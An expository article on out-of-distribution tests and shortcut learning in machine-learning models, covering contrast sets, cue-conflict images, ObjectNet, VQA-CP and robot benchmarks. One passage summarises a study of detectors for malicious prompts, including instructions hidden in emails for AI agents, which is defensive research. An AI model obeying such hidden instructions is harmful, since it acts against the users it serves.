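Most current language models answer from a written prompt without fine-tuning on MultiNLI, so BERT's scores do not predict theirs. Some still lean heavily towards one answer. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tested 29 models on valid and invalid inferences, phrased so that the right answer was sometimes "yes" and sometimes "no". The smallest Qwen3 model said "yes" to almost everything. It was right on 99.7% of the valid inferences in their affirmative form and 3.0% of the invalid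 ones, for an overall accuracy of 54.8%. The paper also reports a stricter "floor" score, which a model cannot raise by doing well only where its habitual answer is right. Only nine models beat the random baseline of 0.5 on this score, including Gemma 4 31B (0.675), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.642) and Claude Opus 4.7 (0.570). Comparing items where the easy answer is right with items where it is wrong exposes a lean towards "yes", just as it exposes the overlap rule.

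### Small edits to single items

HANS sentences are short and artificial, so they differ from MultiNLI in more than the suspect feature. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) starts from real test items instead. An expert makes a small edit that changes the right answer and leaves almost everything else in place, including any artefacts. The original and its edited versions form a *contrast set*.

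One of their examples pairs two photographs with the true statement that two similarly coloured chow dogs are face to face in one image. Changing "two" to "three", or the dogs to cats, makes the statement false. A model that answered from some clue in the rest of the sentence would give the same answer as before and be wrong.

The researchers did this for ten datasets, using a model on each that was at or near the best of its time. They reported accuracy on the edited items and *consistency*, the percentage of contrast sets in which the model gets every item right, including the original. Consistency is much stricter. With one edit per item, a model that gave the same answer before and after each edit would get one of each pair right, so it would score 50% for accuracy across the pairs and zero for consistency.

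| Dataset and task | Original test | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, sentiment of film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| NLVR2, statements about pairs of images | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| DROP, reading with arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| English parsing, attachment of phrases | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The DROP scores measure overlap with the right answer rather than plain accuracy. The parser had to decide, for example, whether "with" belongs to "demanded" or "talks" in "They demanded talks with local US commanders". The edited version ends "with great urgency", so "with" belongs to "demanded". A consistency of 17.3% means that the parser almost always kept the same attachment whatever followed "with", although it had scored 95.7% on a standard parsing test.

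Editing an item can also make it harder. The researchers checked for this by answering items themselves, with different people writing and answering. They scored 94.3% on original IMDb reviews and 93.9% on edited ones. On Quoref, which asks who or what a passage refers to, their score fell from 95.2% to 88.4%. They did not check DROP, where the model's score fell the most of the ten datasets. Some DROP edits deliberately added reasoning steps, so part of that fall may have nothing to do with shortcuts. Added steps don't account for all of it, because the model scored lower when an edit changed the order of events (47.3) than when it added a step (67.5).

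Most edits took one to three minutes, so one person could edit 1,000 items in about a week. Gardner and colleagues advise dataset builders to write the edits before release, without consulting a model's answers, because otherwise the edits become skewed towards that model's weaknesses. They also stress that failing an edited item shows that a model has the wrong rule near that item, but passing doesn't confirm that it has the right one, since nobody can write every possible edit.

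### Two cues in conflict

In a cue-conflict test, two features of the same item point to different answers. The best-known images come from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), which used a technique called style transfer to give an object of one kind the surface of another, as with the elephant-skinned cat. As *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) explains, the measure counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

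shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

People chose shape 95.9% of the time. Three early networks chose it far less often: AlexNet 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2% and VGG-16 17.2%. These percentages exclude answers that matched neither cue. They show how often shape was chosen over the conflicting cue, but not whether a network ignores the cue it didn't choose, or how it would do on an ordinary photograph where both cues agree.

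Images that set shape against texture may not present the two cues at equal strength, which a fair test requires. In many of them, the texture covers the whole picture while the shape occupies only part of it. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) whitened the backgrounds and then gradually restored them, and the network's preference for texture rose as the backgrounds returned. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) makes a similar criticism, and adds that the human participants answered by clicking icons that showed each object's outline, which may have biased them towards shape.

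### New data under controls

Designers can also collect new examples of the missing combinations. *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) describes a test set of 50,000 photographs that crowd workers took in their own homes. The researchers told each worker what kind of object to use, how to turn it, where to put it and where to photograph it from. They chose the background, rotation and viewpoint at random, so none of these should predict the object.

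ObjectNet has 313 classes of object, and 113 of them also appear in ImageNet, the dataset on which most networks of the time had trained. The comparison uses only these shared classes, which account for 18,574 photographs according to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022). Barbu and colleagues tested six networks, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5 (2018), and found that performance fell by 40–45% compared with ImageNet. Networks that did better on ImageNet also did better on ObjectNet, but the gap remained large. These results are for networks trained on ImageNet and can't be assumed to hold for current models, which learn from much larger and more varied collections.

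The cause of such a drop is debatable. The objects in ObjectNet are mostly centred and unobstructed, which should make the test easier. But *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) argues that many of the photographs show several objects in a cluttered room. A network may then fail because it names the wrong object in the photograph, rather than because it relies on an object's usual background. The paper favours testing networks on the region around each object.

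ObjectNet varies background, rotation and viewpoint at once, so its overall score also doesn't show which of them caused a failure. Each photograph is labelled with all three, so researchers can at least compare results across these conditions. Narrower experiments make the cause clearer. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) used images of the same computer-modelled object upright and rotated, with no background in either, so any difference in performance must come from the rotation. Such images are less realistic than photographs taken in people's homes.

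Barbu and colleagues also tried to keep the test out of training data. ObjectNet comes without a training set, and its licence forbids adjusting a model's parameters on its images. Every image has a red border one pixel wide so that researchers can search for copies in other datasets. Users must remove the border before testing.

### Corrupted inputs and unseen sources

The designs described so far start with a suspect feature. Two other designs can reveal dependencies that nobody has thought of, but they identify the cause less precisely.

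One way to change a suspect feature is to corrupt the input. ImageNet-C, for example, applies 15 kinds of damage, such as noise and blur, to standard test images without changing the object or the right answer. A failure shows that the model depends on some detail that the damage destroyed, but not which detail. It could be an artefact or a part of the object that people would use too.

The other is to hold out a whole source of data. The X-rays from Indiana were a test of this kind: the task stayed the same, but the hospital, its equipment and its patients all changed together. (ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark, holds out the rule itself, since each test puzzle has a new one.)

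*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) applied the idea to software that detects malicious prompts, such as requests for harmful information and instructions hidden in an email for an AI agent to obey. It combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts. Its main detector is a simple statistical classifier that uses the internal activity of a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, recorded while the model processes a prompt.

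The detector's AUC was 0.997 on held-out prompts from sources that were also in the training data. Fomin then merged one small dataset into another, which left 17, and tested the detector on each dataset after training it on the other 16. The AUC across these unseen sources was 0.912. With three other language models in place of Llama, the drop in AUC from familiar to unseen sources ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

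The overall figure does not show how much the results varied between sources. On the six datasets that had official test sets for comparison, leaving out the source lowered accuracy by between 1.2 and 25.4 points. On one unseen dataset, the detector built on Llama caught 98.9% of the attacks, while the one built on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

Shortcuts were available because six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. A classifier could label any prompt from these 11 datasets correctly by recognising its source, and a separate classifier identified the source correctly 96.6% of the time. But when Fomin removed 14 features he had identified as shortcuts, the AUC barely changed, and he does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. An unseen dataset may also contain unfamiliar kinds of attack, which would be hard even for a detector that doesn't use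 shortcuts.

### A separate rate for shortcuts

When a classifier must choose between cow and camel, the only wrong answer for a cow standing on sand is "camel", which is also the answer the background suggests. Robots can fail in many more ways, so in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) counted failures that follow the cue separately from other failures.

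In one simulated experiment, researchers trained a robot controller to produce movements from camera images and a written instruction. The training data showed task A only from camera view A and task B only from camera view B. For the OOD test, the researchers swapped the views, giving instruction A with view B and instruction B with view A. A controller that follows instructions should still carry out the correct task, while one that has learned to rely on the viewpoint should carry out the wrong one.

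The *shortcut rate* is the percentage of crossed trials in which the robot attempts the task that matches the visual cue instead of the one in the instruction. The two controllers below had trained on the largest difference in viewpoint:

| Controller | Success, usual pairs | Success, crossed pairs | Shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |

π0 carried out the wrong task nearly every time, while SmolVLA never went for the wrong object and failed for some other reason. Judged by success alone, though, both look like controllers that took a shortcut. More varied viewpoints in the training data might help both, but only π0 needs to learn to use the instruction.

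Gerigk and colleagues found that a real robot can also follow a cue instead of its instructions. A variant of SmolVLA had learned to move a green cup to the right and a purple cup to the left. When instructions contradicted the colours, it succeeded in 57.5% of trials and followed the colour in 17.5%. In a second version, a blue towel also lay in the background whenever the cup was purple. When both cues contradicted the instruction, the robot followed the cues every time. Each condition had only one trained model, with 20 trials per combination, so the 57.5% and 17.5% figures are rough.

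### Three conditions for a good test

Two of the three conditions that Geirhos and colleagues set for a good OOD test are a clear shift between the training and test data and a well-defined intended solution. People need not be able to see the shift, and one way to check for it is to train a classifier to tell the two datasets apart. Tests built from minimal edits usually meet the second condition easily, because an expert writes each new answer.

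The third is that most current models struggle with the test. This is sensible advice for researchers with limited time, since many possible tests would reveal nothing, but whether a test qualifies depends on which models exist at the time. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common-sense reasoning. Its designers meant to rule out shortcuts, but language models began to do suspiciously well, and closer study found more shortcuts than anyone had foreseen.

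The condition can also mislead designers who pursue it directly. If they keep the items that a certain model gets wrong, the test will make that model, and probably others like it, look worse than they are. The study of unusual poses chose half of its rotated images because the network EfficientNet had misclassified them, so it also compared people and networks on the half that EfficientNet had classified correctly.

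A low score also does not establish that the models took a shortcut, because models struggle with ambiguous or wrongly labelled items too. Human scores help rule out such faults, so the 97% that linguists scored on HANS matters as much as BERT's 4%. HANS met the third condition for BERT trained on MultiNLI, but stopped meeting it after the same model was trained on 30,000 additional examples, although the test had not changed.

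## What a score on such a test does and does not show

People can draw the wrong conclusion from an OOD score even when nobody has tried to raise it. They usually take a low score to mean that the model relies on a shortcut, and a high score to mean that it does not. But a model can score low because the items are hard or their labels doubtful, and it can score high because its shortcut still works on the new data.

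### Low scores with other causes

A low score is evidence of a shortcut only if a model without the shortcut would have scored higher. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) makes this comparison with ColoredMNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits in which the link between colour and answer changes in the test. After training on 500 images, an ordinary network scored 69.0% on the test. A network that saw the digits in grey, and so couldn't use colour, scored 82.0%. Colour explains about 13 of the 31 points that the ordinary network lost, and the other 18 have some other cause, such as the small number of training images. With 2,000 images, the ordinary network scored 90.0% and the grey-image network scored 93.0%.

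Researchers can rarely make such a clean comparison for language, because they can't remove a feature from a sentence as easily as they can remove colour from an image. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, objected more broadly to language tests on which current models do badly. By then, the best models had matched or passed human scores on the standard benchmarks while still failing simple examples. Some researchers responded by building tests from items that an existing model gets wrong. This guarantees low scores, but Bowman and Dahl argue that it obscures the abilities a benchmark should measure.

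Suppose the existing model handles negation well and pronouns badly. A test built only from the items it gets wrong will contain many pronoun items and few negation items, so a new model that is bad at negation loses few points. The new model can even rank first just by making different mistakes from the old one, because the test leaves out most of the items it would get wrong.

Bowman and Dahl would rather keep the random split and improve the data. They propose four criteria for a benchmark:

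1. Validity: a good score should imply that the model does the task robustly within the benchmark's own domain. The items have to cover the full range of language in that domain, with so few artefacts that a model can't get close to human scores by using them.
2. Reliable labels: annotators should remove mistakes and deal properly with ambiguity. Earlier research had found that about 20% of the items in several inference datasets were significantly ambiguous.
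3. Statistical power: the test should be large and hard enough to detect differences that matter. Moving from 80% to 81% removes 5% of a model's errors, and a few thousand items can detect it. Moving from 98% to 98.1% also removes 5% of the errors, but detecting that takes about a hundred times as many items.
4. Social bias: the benchmark should reveal harmful biases and should not reward them.

They thought no benchmark for a difficult, broad language task met all four criteria. Meeting them would also be expensive. They estimated that a simple inference dataset with 500,000 items and ten labels per item would cost over $1 million.

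A random-split test can't confirm the proposal's first criterion because, as *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021) points out, the test shares the biases of the training data.

The objection also applies much better to some OOD tests than to others. HANS, for example, targets suspected rules rather than one model's mistakes. Bowman and Dahl accept expert-written sets as diagnostics for particular failures and consider contrast sets a promising addition to crowdsourced tests. The remaining dispute is over whether such a test should be the main benchmark for a task. Bowman and Dahl have a good case that it should not, since HANS covers three rules and a model could avoid all three and still be poor at inference in general.

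### Tests built against one model

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured how selecting test items by one model's failures affects models' scores. Their filtering algorithm, AFLite, trains many weak classifiers on a model's internal representations of the items and deletes the items that these classifiers reliably get right. They ran it on four datasets with each of 18 models as the "adversary", and scored all 18 models on each filtered test.

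Stronger adversaries generally produced harder tests. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI validation set, but none scored above 45% on the items that remained after filtering with the strongest adversary, a version of DeBERTa. Guessing would give about 33%. The models' ranking also changed considerably between adversaries. Some change is expected, because when all the scores lie between 35% and 45%, a few items can move a model several places.

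When Phang and colleagues filtered a test with a pretrained model and then evaluated that same model on it, the model nearly always fell several places in the ranking and never rose, which is harder to explain as noise. They saw signs of the same effect in ANLI, an inference dataset whose writers tried to fool a particular model. RoBERTa-Large was the target for two parts of the dataset, where it scored well below chance while most other models scored at about chance. Its lower score mainly reflects its role in building the test, so it does not show that RoBERTa-Large relies more on shortcuts than the others.

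The filtered tests also contained more items on which people disagreed. Five annotators had labelled each validation item in SNLI and MultiNLI, and agreement was lower on the items that stronger adversaries left in the test. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether these items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

They still consider adversarial tests workable, because the tests were harder for nearly all the models, not only for the one used as the adversary. They recommend evaluating a wide range of models and not judging a test's difficulty by the score of the model that helped build it.

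### High scores from shared shortcuts

The opposite inference, from a high score to the absence of a shortcut, assumes that the shortcut stops working on the new data. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, checked this for question answering, where a model reads a passage and picks out the words that answer a question. They took ten models trained on the dataset SQuAD and ranked them in two ways. One ranking used accuracy on five other question-answering datasets, all of which researchers had used as OOD tests. The other used the models' measured reliance on five known shortcuts:

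- choosing words that are close to the question's words in the passage;
- choosing the first name of the right type, such as the first person for a "who" question;
- choosing an answer that contains rare words from the question;
- choosing an answer that shares any words with the question;
- choosing an answer of a typical length.

One study measured a model's reliance on a shortcut by dividing SQuAD's validation items into those the shortcut solves and those it doesn't, then calculating the relative drop in accuracy from the first group to the second. A model that scored 90% on the first group and 81% on the second would have a reliance of 10%.

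They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which depends on how many pairs of models two rankings put in the same order. It is 1 if they agree on every pair, 0 if they agree on half and −1 if they agree on none. Ignoring ties, the proportion of pairs in agreement is (1 + τ)/2, which gives the last column here:

| Test | τ with the average shortcut ranking | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
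| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 91% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 88% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 88% |
| SQuAD (in-domain) | 0.70 | 85% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 63% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 55% |

The paper is inconsistent about two of these values, giving 0.87 for TriviaQA and 0.78 for AdversarialQA elsewhere. Either way, NaturalQuestions ranks the models by shortcut reliance barely better than chance, and much worse than in-domain testing does.

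The advantage of the three better OOD tests over SQuAD is small. Ten models make 45 pairs, so the difference between 0.70 and 0.75 amounts to about one pair. The comparison may also favour SQuAD, because both the in-domain scores and the measurements of reliance came from its validation items. For SearchQA and NaturalQuestions, though, the shortfall is 10 to 14 pairs, which is too large to be explained by one or two near-ties.

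The choice of test can change which model a developer picks. T5-Large ranked first on both NewsQA and NaturalQuestions, but its accuracy fell by an average of 4.65% when a shortcut didn't apply. ELECTRA-Large had the smallest average drop, 3.61%, and tied for first on SQuAD itself.

This is partly because the datasets share shortcuts. Štefánik and colleagues trained the same model, RoBERTa-Large, on each dataset in turn and measured its reliance on SQuAD's shortcuts. The average drop was 3.17% after training on SQuAD. It was similar after training on AdversarialQA (2.79%), NewsQA (3.09%) or NaturalQuestions (3.22%), and about five times as large after training on TriviaQA (15.28%) or SearchQA (16.21%). The models evidently learned these shortcuts from the other datasets too, so the shortcuts must often produce right answers there. A SQuAD model that uses the same shortcuts will then do well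 on the supposedly new data.

Shared shortcuts do not explain which tests ranked models well, however. Scores on TriviaQA tracked reliance on shortcuts best, although training on it produced one of the most dependent models. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that format matters. SearchQA's passages contain markers between sections and NaturalQuestions' passages contain references, so scores on these tests may largely reflect how well a model copes with unfamiliar layout. The researchers did not test this directly. They also measured only shortcuts that earlier researchers had found, and the ten models may rely on others.

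### When a shift is large enough to penalise a shortcut

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that OOD accuracy closely followed accuracy on data like the training data. This held across many models and several kinds of shift, including new satellite images and wildlife photographs. The models that did best in-domain therefore mostly did best elsewhere too, whereas if shortcuts matter, they should sometimes do worse. The relationship was weaker for some artificially corrupted images and for a tissue-classification dataset.

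This pattern could mean that harmful shortcuts are rare. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue instead, in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, that most of the tests don't change the shortcut enough to harm a model that uses it.

The cows and camels show how this can happen. Suppose again that 95% of the training photographs have the usual background. Model A is the mixed model from before, which goes by the background in 40% of photographs. Model B ignores the background, recognises the animal in 80% of photographs and guesses in the rest, so it always scores 90%. Their scores depend on how many test photographs have the usual background:

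| Photographs with the usual background | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (random split) | 98% | 90% |
| 80% | 92% | 90% |
| 75% | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 80% | 90% |
| 5% | 62% | 90% |

A test in which 80% of the photographs have the usual backgrounds is OOD for these models, and the shortcut works less well on it than in training. Model A still scores higher, so anyone who ranked the two by this test would choose the one with the shortcut. If B recognises every animal that A does, it is right 75% of the time on the photographs where A uses the background, so B scores higher only when the background is right less than 75% of the time.

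Salaudeen and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a distribution shift to reveal reliance on a shortcut. They show that when these conditions hold, "accuracy on the line", the strong correlation between models' in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, disappears. Most of the leading OOD datasets they audited showed this correlation. They suggest looking for real-world events that break a correlation in the data, such as a pandemic.

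A test can be very different from the training data without breaking the spurious correlations that shortcuts rely on. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) distinguishes *diversity shift*, where test inputs come from a region that training did not cover, from *correlation shift*, where the link between a shortcut and the answer changes or reverses. FMoW, the satellite dataset that Miller and colleagues used, is mainly a diversity shift. According to *Spawrious* (2023), its test images are several years newer than its training images but do not reverse the spurious correlations in the training data.

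The strength of the correlation during training also matters. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), researchers added artificial correlations to medical data and flipped them in the test. Models given ordinary training relied completely on the correlation, and so scored below chance, only when it was extreme.

Whether in-domain and OOD accuracy rise together along a straight line ("accuracy on the line") depends on how the models were trained as well as on the test. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes experiments on coloured digits in which models with better in-domain accuracy also had better OOD accuracy when few training labels were wrong, but worse OOD accuracy when many were. Wrong labels also reversed the relationship on a version of FMoW, unless training stopped before the models had fitted those labels. A straight line is therefore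 a reason to suspect that a test doesn't penalise shortcuts, but results from one set of models aren't enough to confirm it.

Averaging can hide the problem as well. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found groups of items within OOD tests on which better in-domain models did not do better, even where overall OOD scores rose linearly with in-domain scores. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes chest X-ray models that improved diagnosis overall but did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged central chest cavity. Anyone who searches enough subsets will find some reversals by chance. Reversals in groups that correspond to a recognisable condition are more convincing, and a hospital would want to know about them whatever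 the average is.

### Shortcuts in the test's own items

A test can also contain its own shortcuts. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose a way to look for them before the test is released. Their audit is for tests that ask questions about images or video, which a model should need to look at to answer. The audit requires only the test's own items, so designers could also apply it to an OOD test.

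The researchers divide the test into five parts at random. They train a language model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions, answer options and right answers from four parts, without any pictures, and score it on the fifth. They do this five times, holding out a different part each time, so that every question is scored by a model that did not train on it. They then compare the average score with the model's score before this training. The difference reflects what the model learned from patterns in the test's text.

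| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench, spatial questions about videos | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench, spatial questions about images | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar, items chosen to need the image | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME, questions about videos | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU, questions that require subject knowledge | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

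The two benchmarks with large gains use questions generated from templates. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2". In CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions that include them, while a bookcase is never the right answer in the 42 that include one.

The usual check, asking a model the questions without the images, would have missed much of this. On multiple-choice questions, untrained Qwen2-7B scored about the same on VSI-Bench (25.5) as on MMStar, but training raised its VSI-Bench score by 13.6 points and its MMStar score by 5.4. MMMU has the opposite problem, since GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. It probably relied on general knowledge, because the audit found little to learn from the test's text.

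A deployed model has not trained on the test's answers, but it can learn the same patterns from similar data. Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 new questions generated from VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose from 36.7 to 57.1 with the video and from 25.9 to 44.7 without it. Because the score rose almost as much without the video, the 20-point improvement with it does not show that the model became much better at understanding space.

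The researchers then used hand-written filters to remove 2,768 of VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions, choosing those that were easy to guess from answer statistics. The trained model's score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with it, so the gap between the two grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4 points on average, so the choice of questions mattered. Automatic filtering that removed the same share of questions produced a gap of 14.1 to 14.7 points.

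The filtered test still has shortcuts, and its mix of question types differs from the original's. A small gain also doesn't show that a benchmark is free of shortcuts, since a better model might find patterns that Qwen2-7B missed, and a model that sees only text cannot find shortcuts in the pictures. Designers also have to judge each flagged question individually. For example, a question about the size of a dishwasher may be easy to guess because dishwashers are nearly all the same size, but that doesn't make it unfair.

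### Robots that do not read their instructions

*What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) audited five simulated benchmarks in which a robot arm carries out tasks, usually from written instructions. The most popular, LIBERO, appeared in 79 papers in March 2026. Researchers often take a high score on it as a sign that a controller understands language and can handle varied situations.

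To test that interpretation, the researchers built a small controller with 90 million parameters that could not process language. Each benchmark has a fixed list of tasks, so the controller received a task number instead of the instruction. On three of LIBERO's four parts, it scored between 98.8% and 100%, within one percentage point of the best published result. On the fourth, it scored 92.4%, compared with a best of 98.8%. These figures slightly overstate its performance, because the researchers tested several saved versions on the benchmark and reported the best score. The controller did much worse than the best published controllers on RoboCasa (18.8% against 79.2%) and RoboTwin 2.0 (about 60% against 96%), whose scenes vary more.

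CALVIN, another of the five, has an explicitly OOD version, which trains controllers on three tabletop scenes and tests them on a fourth. The score is the average number of tasks completed out of five. The small controller scored 3.24, well below the best published result of 4.78. It still beat the widely used RoboFlamingo, which has three billion parameters and does read the instructions, but scored 2.48.

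The new scene is a narrower test than it looks, because the blocks on the table always start in the same positions in the official test, whereas in training they start in many. When Jiang and colleagues drew new positions from the training range, the score of a strong controller, X-VLA, fell from 4.17 to 3.14, and the scores of two others fell by 0.75 and 0.50. When they kept the fixed positions and drew new sequences of tasks, scores changed by at most 0.11. The controllers therefore depended on where the blocks started, but had not memorised particular test sequences.

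Many reported improvements are also too small to confirm from the published averages. Only 19.8% of the claims of a new best result on LIBERO were provably significant. The rest may be real, but confirming them would require results for individual trials, which most papers do not publish.

Jiang and colleagues do not claim that high-scoring controllers lack the abilities in question, because a capable controller would score well too. Their last case shows that the meaning of a score depends on the training data. SimplerEnv tests controllers in a simulation, and researchers read a high score as successful transfer because the usual training data are recordings of real robots. X-VLA completed 92 of 96 trials. Jiang and colleagues then trained a tiny controller for each task, using 120 demonstrations in total, all recorded in the simulation itself under conditions close to the test's. Together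 these controllers completed 91 trials. SimplerEnv's rules allow any training data, so the benchmark was OOD for X-VLA but close to a random-split test for the tiny controllers.

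## How a test becomes a target: the case of VQA-CP

A well-designed OOD test can stop being informative once researchers compete on it. This happened to VQA-CP, which tests whether a model uses a picture to answer a question about it. The first method designed for VQA-CP scored 31.30%, and by 2019 another had reached 52.01%. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney et al., 2020) describes a program that guesses at random without using the pictures. It beat all the published methods in the paper's comparison on two of the test's three kinds of question.

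### How a dataset becomes the standard

A dataset usually becomes a field's benchmark through repeated use, without anyone deciding that it should. Researchers with a new method have to show that it improves on older ones, and the easiest way is to run it on the dataset that earlier papers used and add a row to the results table. The next group has more rows to compare with, and reviewers come to expect the comparison. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) describes high benchmark scores as a form of scientific capital, which researchers seek and the field uses to rank their work. It also cites the complaint that papers need a record score on a well-known benchmark to be published, and that this holds back new ideas.

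One study used the Papers With Code catalogue to measure how far research concentrates on a few datasets. For each of 133 tasks, such as sentiment analysis, it calculated a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if papers use all the datasets equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. By 2020 the median was 0.60. After allowing for each task's size and age, the estimated rise since 2015 was 0.113, with a weaker trend in language processing. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the uses counted.

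Koch and colleagues see good reasons for some of this concentration. Large datasets are expensive to build, and researchers need to work with a benchmark for a while to establish whether it measures anything useful. But concentration also means many groups spend years trying to raise their scores on the same test.

The result is an example of Goodhart's law, which Teney and colleagues quote as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A test score is informative as long as it rises mostly because models get better at the task. When publication depends on the score, researchers try many changes and keep those that raise it. Some of these changes make the model better at the task, while others exploit a peculiarity of the test. If exploiting the peculiarity is easier than improving at the task, it may account for most of the rise in the score.

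### Gaming without meaning to

Researchers can game a test deliberately or by accident. A researcher might try fifty settings, each for a legitimate reason, and publish the one with the highest score. If some of those settings exploit a peculiarity of the test, she will probably publish one of them, even if she doesn't know the peculiarity exists. One conference reviewer of *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* wrote that earlier methods had "(inadvertently) gamed" VQA-CP.

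A model can overfit to a test's items or to its shift. Suppose the test that swaps backgrounds, with nearly all the cows on sand and nearly all the camels on grass, has 1,000 photographs. A developer might adjust a model until it happens to do well on those 1,000. This is *overfitting to the items*, and the gain disappears on 1,000 new photographs with swapped backgrounds.

Another developer might build in the rule "grass means camel", which is *overfitting to the shift*. The rule does just as well on new photographs with swapped backgrounds, so collecting more of them won't expose it. It fails when the backgrounds are random, and it fails badly on ordinary photographs. Detecting it requires testing on a different kind of shift, or at least on data like the training data.

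### A split that punishes guessing

In visual question answering (VQA), a model receives a picture and a question about it, and usually chooses from a list of a thousand or more answers. Models can do surprisingly well without the picture, by answering "2" to questions that start with "how many" and "white" to questions about colour. To counter this, VQA v2, the most popular dataset, pairs each question with two similar pictures that have different answers. The pairing weakened these patterns but didn't remove them, and the training and test data still shared those that remained.

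In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) changed the split instead. They pooled VQA v2's training and validation questions and grouped those that shared both an answer and a prefix (the first few words, such as "what color is the"). They then assigned each whole group to either training or test. For example, all the questions with this prefix and the answer "white" might go into training, whether they were about dogs or plates, and all those with the answer "black" into the test set.

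Their algorithm was also designed to ensure that words in the test questions appeared in training. Each time it put a group into the test set, it added to the training set the group that supplied most of the words still missing there. It stopped once the test set had about a third of the data. The result, VQA-CP v2 (for "changing priors"), has about 438,000 training questions and 220,000 test questions, and 99% of the content words in the test questions also appear in training.

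Agrawal and colleagues trained existing models on each split in turn:

| Model | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the prefix's most common training answer | 32.06% | 8.76% |
| Neural network that reads only the question | 43.01% | 15.95% |
| Stacked Attention Networks, a widely used model | 52.02% | 24.96% |
| MCB, winner of a 2016 VQA competition | 59.71% | 36.33% |

The prefix rule would have scored zero on VQA-CP if the annotators had always agreed on the answers. Stacked Attention Networks lost 27.06 points, the same number as the network that received no images, which suggests that they too depended heavily on the question. The test worked well as a diagnosis of the models of 2017.

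Agrawal and colleagues also proposed a model, GVQA, which separates recognising what is in the picture from deciding which answers would make sense. This was the method that scored 31.30%. Other methods followed, and by 2020 VQA-CP was the standard OOD benchmark for the task.

### What it is worth to know the split

Suppose that for questions starting "is there a", the right answer is "yes" 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the test. A program that guesses "yes" and "no" as often as they occur in training is right when it guesses "yes" and the answer is "yes", or guesses "no" and the answer is "no":

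0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%.

Someone who knows how the test was made can weight each answer by the inverse of its training frequency. The weights are 1/0.9 for "yes" and 1/0.1 for "no". Scaled to add up to one, they become 0.1 and 0.9, and the score is

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%.

Always answering "no" would score even higher, at 90%. None of these programs uses the picture or any part of the question after the prefix.

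VQA-CP's construction makes it hard to avoid reversing answer frequencies between training and test. If a question prefix has only two possible answers, "yes" and "no", and all the "yes" questions go into training, any test questions with that prefix must have the answer "no". In practice, disagreement between annotators blurs this separation, but Teney and colleagues found that the answer frequencies for a given prefix in training were still roughly the inverse of those in test.

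A randomised test wouldn't reward this knowledge. If half the test questions with each prefix had the answer "yes", a program that said "yes" with probability q, without looking at the picture, would score

0.5q + 0.5(1 − q) = 50%,

whatever q was. VQA v2 comes closer to this because of its paired pictures, and there inverting the training frequencies gained nothing. Random guessing scored 65.55% on yes/no questions with the training frequencies and 64.11% with the inverted ones. (Both exceed 50%, probably because the scoring gives partial credit for answers that only some annotators gave.)

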